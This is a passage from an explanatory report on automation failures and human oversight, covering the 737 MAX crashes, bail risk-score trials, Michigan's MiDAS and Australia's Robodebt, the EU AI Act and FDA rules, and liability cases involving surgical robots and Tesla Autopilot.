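On October 29, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that MCAS controlled, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't correct its trim by hand, and MCAS activated again after they restored power to the motor.

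Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this by moving the nose down in a simulator, without the other effects of a failed sensor. The real crews also faced a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

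Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and pilots who already flew older 737s could qualify for the MAX with a short computer course. Certification and training were both weaker than they appeared. Having two pilots did not help enough, because neither had been told about the software. The reporting system did not prevent the second crash either. After the first, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

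The investigations led to a better design. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors, activated only once per event and could no longer overpower the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training. These changes better equipped crews to respond and made the aircraft less dependent on their reacting in time.

### Whether automation erodes pilots' skills

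Studies of pilots support the concern about deskilling, though more for some skills than others. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, but the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as age. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots who had recently done more manual flying performed better on some measures.

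Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning held up fairly well even when they seldom practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing instrument failures. Pilots who reported thinking about the flight while the automation was on tended to do better. With so few pilots, the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a doctor who lets AI read scans may lose judgment sooner than manual technique.

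### What hospitals have and lack

Hospitals that use AI have some of aviation's safeguards, mostly in weaker form.

| Safeguard | Airlines | US hospitals using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Analysis of possible failures, plus tests | FDA clearance for many tools, seldom with evidence on patient outcomes |
| Training on the product | Required, with regular simulator tests | Varies by hospital; no general license for each tool |
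| Second person | Always | Uncommon |
| Reporting of harm | Required | Required of manufacturers and, for some events, of hospitals |
| Reporting of near misses | Established confidential system | Voluntary, and new for AI |
| Independent investigation | NTSB | No equivalent national body |
| Count of uses | Flights and flight hours | Rarely published |

Hospitals could adopt some of these measures without new laws. They could test clinicians on cases with planted AI errors, as airlines test pilots on engine failures, and record how often each tool is used. They can't easily create an independent investigator. England has had one since 2023, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which looks for the causes of harm without assigning blame. A US counterpart would need legal power to obtain software logs from manufacturers.

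## Algorithmic decisions in courts, benefits and insurance

A wrong decision about bail, benefits or insurance can go unnoticed more easily than a crash. A judge finds out if a defendant released before trial misses a court date or is arrested again, but never learns whether detaining a defendant was necessary, because a detained person cannot miss a court date. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that only mistakes of leniency are visible, which may push judges to be harsh.

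People may also disagree about what counts as an error. An algorithm that predicts arrests partly predicts where the police are active. A judge may knowingly give a 19-year-old with a high risk score a short sentence because young people seem less to blame. Benefit fraud requires intent, which wage records do not show.

### The Public Safety Assessment trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate two risks from 1 to 6: missing a court date and committing a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. Each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning these scores into a bail recommendation.

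*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomized trial of a pretrial risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge could ignore it. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which releases defendants on a written promise to return, and cash bail, which keeps them in jail unless they pay.

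The first analysis covered 1,891 defendants. Judges set cash bail for 25.6% of them with the PSA and 25.2% without it. There was weak evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient toward women and stricter toward high-risk men.

Judges could still have set the same amount of bail but chosen more suitable people for it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, therefore tested whether the decisions became more accurate. They considered two kinds of error: releasing someone who then offends, and setting cash bail for someone who would not have offended if released. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but random assignment makes the groups comparable, so both should contain the same share of people who would not offend if released. If judges release more of these people in one group, they must be setting needless bail for fewer of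 them.

The counts from the first analysis show how this works for new crimes:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

With the PSA, wrongful releases were about 1 percentage point less common and needless bail a little under 1 point less common. The total error rate was therefore nearly 2 points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between defendants, and found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

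Following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have imposed bail needlessly more often than the judges' own decisions did. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts as the PSA. A newer model given only those facts might do better, but it would still lack the police affidavit and the lawyers' statements that the judges had.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results. Seeing the PSA moved judges' decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA and 58% when the judge did not. The share of all defendants accused of a new crime did not differ significantly between the two groups (28% with the PSA and 27% without),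 nor did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, and bail may have deterred few people. They estimate that about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that share also holds for defendants who score 5, moving 13 in every 100 to cash bail would prevent misconduct by fewer than one defendant. In that case, even a much better score could hardly have improved the outcomes.

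The design may also have understated the PSA's influence, since judges who saw it in half their cases could have applied what they learned to the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases can affect the results of such trials.

### How often judges depart from risk scores

A second trial, in Utah, had 9,855 cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges were usually harsher than the PSA in Utah and usually more lenient in Dane County. The table gives each kind of disagreement as a share of all cases.

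| | Bail although the PSA favored release | Release although the PSA did not favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, PSA hidden | 9.4% | 20.7% |
| Dane County, PSA shown | 7.4% | 17.1% |
| Utah, PSA hidden | 52.7% | 5.0% |
| Utah, PSA shown | 46.1% | 5.6% |

When the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) favored release, Utah judges set bail in about 80% of cases where they did not see its recommendation and 72% where they did. It is unclear how many of these decisions were mistakes. In the group where judges did not see the PSA, 14% of defendants given bail against its recommendation were accused of a new crime within two years, but nobody knows how many would have been if the judge had released them. Whether the PSA improved decisions also depends on values, because the decisions made with it looked better the more weight Imai and colleagues gave to the harm of bail itself.

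Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to separate judges' values from their skill. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so a judge would not look worse for preferring to release more people. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the outcomes of lenient judges' cases to estimate what would have happened to people detained by stricter judges if they had been released.

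About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same number. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding the algorithm at random. The roughly 10% of judges who beat the algorithm apparently made better use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health, drug use and ability to pay. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by irrelevant events. They detained more low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant who was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

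These results may be compatible with those from Dane County, where judges did better than the PSA, because the PSA there was stricter, recommending cash bail for about 37% of defendants when the judges set it for about 25%. An algorithm can rank people well and still have a bad threshold, as Google's mammography AI did in London. The mid-Atlantic study removed this problem by matching the release rates. It relies on extrapolation, but its results were similar with several statistical methods.

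Judges depart from algorithmic recommendations more often for some groups than for others. In Kentucky, they were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black, according to a 2019 study described by The Intercept (2020). *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges in Virginia were more lenient toward young defendants than the state's tool recommended. Fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the tool recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one. Using the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but strict compliance would have raised it by 15. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. If the only goal is to prevent crime, leniency toward young people at high risk looks like an error,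 but many judges consider youth a legitimate reason for a lighter sentence.

A recommendation can also change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. Kentucky judges were already receiving defendants' risk levels in 2011, when the legislature recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone increased such releases by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a bad outcome if they had followed official advice. But the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). One possible reason is that some of the Kentucky defendants could have paid bail anyway. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider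 research and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency ran its MiDAS software without human backup from October 1, 2013, to August 7, 2015, according to Government Technology. The software could find that someone had committed fraud and demand the money back, with penalties of up to four times the original amount.

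Many findings came from averaging wages. Employers reported each worker's total pay for a quarter, and the agency spread it evenly across the weeks. A person who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have earned $500 a week for all 13 weeks, including those spent unemployed. In a federal lawsuit, claimants also alleged that MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer checked and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud.

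The system's record was very poor. A state audit found that judges had upheld only 8% of the agency's misrepresentation findings (FOX 17, 2016). The agency then reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the most complete figures, covering 62,784 unappealed fraud penalties. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator.

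These are shares of fraud findings, not of all claims, so they do not measure how often MiDAS wrongly accused claimants in general. Some findings were reversed for lack of proof. The agency reversed those based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so a few people who had committed fraud may have been cleared. According to the agency, most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

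The error rate was about half as high when investigators were involved, but they may have received different kinds of cases. The figures also leave out everyone the investigators cleared, so they don't show what share of the computer's errors people caught. They do show that many errors remained after human review. The agency explained why in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), when it had reviewed about half the cases that involved staff. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. In another 15%, staff obtained new information by contacting the claimant, which someone could have tried before making the accusation.

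The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later began refunding $20.8 million. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year, by which time some claimants had waited nearly nine years.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the recipient did not provide further evidence, the government divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as their income for each two-week period.

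Suppose someone earned A$1,500 every two weeks for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging the annual income gives A$750 per two-week period, so the person seems to have left A$750 unreported in each of the 13 periods without work. This produces a false debt even though the annual total is correct. Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, and many people need benefits because their income is unsteady.

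The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on this method was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

### Denials of care by insurers

The families of two deceased patients are suing UnitedHealth Group, a large US health insurer, over nH Predict, software that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital. In the lawsuit, filed in 2023, they allege that the company used the software to deny coverage and override doctors' decisions, in breach of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run alternatives to the government's insurance for older people. The news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. UnitedHealth's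 Optum unit denies that the tool determines coverage. Optum says the tool helps staff tell families and caregivers what care a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

No court had decided between these accounts by August 2026. In March, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The order gives the plaintiffs evidence to examine, but it is not a finding that the software made errors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) calls the case a "putative" class action, meaning the court had not yet approved the class. In August, the two sides were arguing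 over a late defense against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

The complaint alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals, which is often repeated as a 90% error rate. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, patients would appeal about 20 of every 10,000 denials and win about 18. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, which could be almost none or almost all of them.

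Appealed denials are a biased sample because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. An appeal may also succeed because of new evidence, even if the first decision was reasonable at the time. The inspector general of the US health department found that patients and providers appealed only about 1% of Medicare Advantage denials between 2014 and 2016, and that insurers overturned 75% of the denials appealed. The inspector general also reviewed a random sample of denied requests for advance approval from June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The two figures cover different years and types of denial, but they show how misleading it can be to estimate error rates from appeals.

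Decisions can be wrong even when no one appeals them. In Michigan, about 93% of the fraud findings in the review period went unappealed, and the agency later reversed 70% of those. Sick or frightened people may give up even when they are right, and some patients die before an appeal could help them.

### Whether required oversight helps

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies have two flaws. First, people mostly cannot provide the protection the policies assume, which fits the experiments on automation bias described earlier. Second, having a human in the process makes everyone feel safer, so agencies adopt flawed software, and its vendors and buyers escape responsibility for the harm it causes. Green proposes that agencies be required to show evidence that the oversight works before they use an algorithm.

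A common argument is that human review works if reviewers have enough time, evidence and authority. Michigan's experience supports part of it. The judges who heard appeals could consider new evidence and overrule the agency, and they rejected most of its misrepresentation findings. The investigators worked with averaged wages and often without the claimant's account, and many of the findings they handled were wrong.

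But the appeal judges saw only about 7% of the cases, so even good review by them could not make the system safe. The computer also made most of the findings alone, so MiDAS is mainly an example of missing oversight, and only the cases that investigators handled illustrate Green's argument. Robodebt is also mainly an example of missing oversight, because the government removed much of the checking that staff had done before. If STAT's report is accurate, UnitedHealth's staff reviewed cases but had little freedom to disagree, which would fit both Green's argument and the reply.

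The bail studies are harder to reconcile with the reply. Time, evidence and authority may be necessary for good review, but they are not enough. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city had full authority and more information than the algorithm, yet about 90% of them did worse by overriding it than the algorithm would have done alone. More time might have helped, but the best judges differed from the others mainly in how they used the information. Judges also get poor feedback, since they never learn which of the people they detained would have caused no trouble.

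Green's demand for evidence seems right for systems like MiDAS, where it would have been easy to meet. If the agency had reinvestigated 50 randomly chosen automatic findings in the first month, it would have reversed about 42 of them at the error rate it later found. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate would have been roughly 71% to 93%, which would have justified switching the system off almost two years earlier.

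## Supervision duties and legal responsibility

Green criticizes human oversight partly because it can let the vendors and buyers of flawed software escape responsibility. Whether they do depends on the law, which gives separate duties to the manufacturer that designs a system, the hospital or agency that buys it, the person who uses it and the regulator that allows it onto the market.

### Who decides that a surgeon is ready

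In the United States, hospitals decide whether a surgeon is ready to use a surgical robot. The FDA clears the robot for sale and a state board licenses the surgeon to practice medicine, but neither makes that decision. Through a process called credentialing, the hospital checks the surgeon's training and record and grants permission for particular procedures. It usually requires a proctor to supervise the surgeon's first few cases.

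No law sets how many supervised cases a surgeon must complete before performing robotic surgery alone. The Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends three to five, then 20 to 24 operations a year, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals can choose other numbers. Intuitive Surgical trains surgeons but has no legal authority to require them to be certified before it sells a hospital the robot. Keenan and colleagues consider the lack of a mandatory standard the most important contributor to legal risk in robotic surgery, and the easiest to correct.

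The review puts the learning curve for prostate removal at 150 to 250 operations, far more than three to five cases. So few cases also can't show that a surgeon is safe. By the zero-failure formula given earlier, five operations without a serious injury are compatible with a true injury rate as high as 45%, and three with a rate as high as 63%. Proctoring is useful mainly because the proctor can judge how the surgeon handles tissue and reacts to problems. The European Society of Coloproctology's 2024 guideline relies on such judgments, calling for a formal assessment of competence after simulation, laboratory practice and supervised operations.

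The yearly minimum may protect more patients than the required number of supervised cases. In the Medicare study of gallbladder removal, 87% of surgeons had done fewer than ten robotic gallbladder removals in ten years. A minimum of 20 a year for that operation would have excluded nearly all the surgeons in the study, unless their other robotic operations counted toward the total.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

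The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides supervision of high-risk AI between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally, as a hospital or benefits office does. High-risk systems include most AI medical devices that need approval from an outside assessment body, and AI that helps judges, triages emergency patients or determines who qualifies for public benefits.

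Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires the deployer to:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
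- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it presents a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, for uses such as courts and benefits, and on August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively, largely because the technical standards companies need were not ready. The European Commission has also proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of these requirements, which would leave most diagnostic AI regulated by the medical device rules.

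Neither article sets the share of a system's errors that overseers must catch. The less experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment gave the right rating in only 20% to 25% of the cases where the AI was wrong. A hospital could train such readers on automation bias and give them full authority to overrule the AI without measuring whether they do better. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively," so a regulator might demand such measurements, but no regulator has yet had the chance to enforce the article. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

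### When US law treats decision support as a device

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, not a patient.
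- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A mammography program fails the first condition, and a chatbot that advises patients directly fails the third. According to the FDA's guidance, software for urgent decisions generally fails the fourth because the user has too little time to review its reasoning.

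The FDA revised that guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition for exempting the software from regulation is that doctors are able to check its advice, whether or not they do. A developer can meet it by displaying sources and reasoning that busy doctors seldom read. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still scored 14 points lower when some of the advice contained planted errors. Showing sources can help when checking them is quick, but the exemption does not require a developer to demonstrate this.

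### The FDA's plans for generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which has no legal force, considers how to regulate generative AI that counts as a medical device. The FDA web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

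*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes rating risk along two axes. The first is how severe the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be. The second is what the software does, in four steps from informing the user, to directing the user toward an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting autonomously. Risk rises with each step because people have fewer opportunities to catch an error.

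The FDA is also considering an evaluation modeled on how doctors qualify. A product would first undergo standardized tests of knowledge and safety. The developer would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, for example by running it silently on current patients. The agency would evaluate the finished product and not just the underlying model, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). One reason for this approach is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample.

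Many products will run on another company's language model, which the product's maker may be unable to inspect. The FDA has therefore raised the idea of master files for these models. Suppliers of other components already use master files to give the agency confidential technical information, which device makers can refer to without seeing it.

Digital Health Insights says a product might pass if it does at least as well as a "reference clinician," but that it is unclear how this standard would fit with legal liability. A program can make fewer errors than the average doctor and still injure a patient through a mistake no competent doctor would make. The paper also raises the option of testing the clinician and the device together. This would be more informative for decision support, since a good model can lose much of its advantage when people reject its correct advice.

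The FDA may accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The trade would protect patients only if the monitoring worked, and the FDA's current incident reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the framework also does not help developers determine whether a generative AI function is a device.

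Binding answers will take some time. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include a draft of its generative AI guidance. The agency also aims to finalize two drafts, one from January 2025 on managing AI devices over their lifetime and one from September 2026 on what makers of surgical robots must submit before sale. Even final guidance states the FDA's current thinking and does not bind companies as a regulation would.

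### Malpractice cases in robotic surgery

When a robotic operation injures someone, US courts usually ask whether the surgeon or hospital fell below the accepted standard of care. A review by Keenan and colleagues summarizes a study by De Ravin and colleagues, who found 61 malpractice cases from 25 states between 2006 and 2021 in the legal database Westlaw. Patients alleged negligent surgery in 82.2% of cases, a missed or wrong diagnosis in 46.7%, delayed treatment in 35.6% and lack of informed consent in 31.1%. Many cases included several claims. Hysterectomy was the most common operation (42.2%).

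Defendants won 77.8% of the cases from 2014 to 2021. Where patients received money, the amounts ranged from $10,087 to $5,008,922, with a mean of $1,251,274.

The percentages apparently describe only the later period, because they correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 45 but not out of 61 (77.8% is 35 of 45). If so, ten cases ended without a defense verdict. If the mean payment comes from those ten, the largest payment would be 40% of the total, and a typical one would be well below $1.25 million. An increase from 16 cases to 45 would be about 180%, though the review puts it at over 250%. Surgeons did many more robotic operations in the later period, so the chance of a lawsuit per operation may not have risen.

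Litigated cases are a poor sample of injuries, so none of these figures can be used to calculate how often robotic surgery harms people through negligence. Most injured patients never sue, and lawyers tend to accept cases with severe harm and clear evidence. Hospitals may settle the strongest claims before they appear in a legal database, which would make the share of defense victories look too high.

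Neither malpractice claims nor the FDA's database can show how responsibility is divided between people and devices. The review concludes that most legal risk comes from human error, not device malfunction. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* describes a second search that appears to support this, in which only two of 123 robotic surgery claims from 2000 to 2017 cited device failure. But malpractice claims are by definition about professional care, and patients who blame the machine may bring a product liability case instead. The FDA's database has the opposite bias because it collects device problems.

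Courts can also divide responsibility within the hospital. In one case in the review, a woman died of sepsis after the team missed a bowel leak from a robotic hysterectomy. The $1.2 million verdict assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In September 2008, a urologist in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. The surgeon had done two such operations under supervision, and this was his first unsupervised one. The robot's maker, Intuitive Surgical, advised new users to start with simple cases and avoid obese patients, but Taylor was severely obese and had previously had abdominal surgery. The surgeon eventually switched to open surgery. Taylor had a torn rectum and serious complications, and died about four years later.

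Taylor's family settled with the surgeon and hospital but took the manufacturer, Intuitive, to trial, where the jury found for the company. The judge had not told the jury that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital. Intuitive argued that warning the surgeon was enough under the learned intermediary doctrine, which usually lets a maker of drugs or medical devices warn the doctor instead of the patient.

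The Washington Supreme Court reversed the decision in February 2017 and ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the hospital needed to know the dangers itself because the hospital had bought the robot and decided who could use it. Warning only the surgeon would not give the hospital the information it needed to set its credentialing rules. The dissenting judges thought the surgeon was the right person to receive the warnings.

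The ruling remains a precedent in Washington, but courts in other states can disagree. The court left the new trial to decide whether Intuitive's warnings were inadequate and whether they had caused Taylor's death. Its reasoning could extend to AI, since a hospital that sets an alarm threshold or decides who reviews the output needs to know how often the program fails. The TruDi lawsuits also concern a manufacturer's responsibility, but the issue is whether the product itself gave surgeons false information.

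### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through an intersection where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. He accepted much of the blame, but Tesla argued that he alone was responsible.

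In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had settled separately, and 33% to Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and gave them a false impression of what it could do. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, nearly three quarters of the $329 million total.

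The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla had already said that it would appeal. The jury's verdict does not bind other courts, but it shows that even when a driver is obviously negligent, a manufacturer can be at fault for making that negligence more likely or more dangerous. The division of responsibility was very different in the Tempe criminal case, where prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

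### New product liability rules for software in Europe

Under product liability law, an injured person generally has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's 1985 rules left it unclear whether software alone was a product. A new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI and programs that run on a company's servers, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

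The manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if the cause is under its control, such as a harmful update or the failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company might therefore be liable for a model that has drifted, even if the model was accurate when the hospital bought it. Courts have yet to decide how far this duty extends. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and this could include the maker of a language model inside another company's product.

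The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the AI Act's oversight rules count as such requirements, a provider that gave users no practical way to notice errors could face this presumption. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect was likely.

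A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a doctor also made a mistake, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital afterwards. In the Benavides case, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of liberty or benefits. A victim of a scheme like Robodebt would therefore need another legal route. National law still governs claims that a hospital was careless, since the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

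### One doctor, two mistakes

Suppose an emergency doctor uses a program that checks head scans for bleeding. The program marks one patient's scan as clear, missing a small bleed. The doctor also misses it, and the patient dies at home. Later, the program marks a bleed on another patient's scan. The doctor takes it for a flaw in the image and discharges the patient, who also dies. The table shows who could be liable in each case under the usual US rules.

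| | Accepts a wrong all-clear | Rejects a correct warning |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes, if a competent doctor would have seen the bleed | Same test, but the recorded warning is damaging evidence |
| Hospital | Yes, for an employee's negligence, or for its own if it ignored known faults | Same, or if it ignored so many false alarms that staff stopped heeding them |
| Manufacturer | Possibly, for a defective design or inadequate warnings about misses | Unlikely, because the output was right |
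| FDA | Almost never, because the law largely protects its decisions from lawsuits | Almost never |

Suing the manufacturer is difficult even in the first case. Every diagnostic program misses some bleeds, so one miss does not prove a defect. US courts also disagree on whether software alone is a product. FDA 510(k) clearance usually doesn't block such a lawsuit, but the more demanding premarket approval blocks many.

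Jurors may judge a radiologist's missed diagnosis more harshly if an AI had caught what the radiologist missed. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, with about half reading the brain-bleed version. In that group, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too and 56% if there was no AI. The participants read a short summary online and didn't hear witnesses as jurors would, but the difference is large.

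Such judgments reward doctors for agreeing with the AI. In the model of human review described earlier, the reviewer corrected 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturned 2% of its correct outputs. If fear of lawsuits halved both figures, the final error rate would rise from 3.9% to about 4.5% with an AI that errs in 5% of cases, but fall from 2.4% to 1.7% with one that errs in 1%. Legal pressure to defer would thus harm patients when the AI's error rate is above about 3.2% and help them when it is lower.

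Liability can instead discourage doctors from following AI advice when it recommends an unusual treatment. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that doctors are legally safest if they follow the standard of care, which would limit AI to confirming what they already planned to do. Experimental evidence is less clear. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found that mock jurors judged doctors more favorably for accepting AI advice to give standard care, but not for rejecting AI advice to give nonstandard care.

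### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers and software, but that people still assign responsibility as if the nearest operator had full control. The operator may have had little information, time or power to prevent the accident.

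One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, then stalled the aircraft. Many accounts emphasized the pilots' errors. Elish does not deny those errors but argues that automation helped create the conditions for them.

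Some experimental evidence supports the idea. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in cars with shared control. When the driver and the machine had both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more than the machine.

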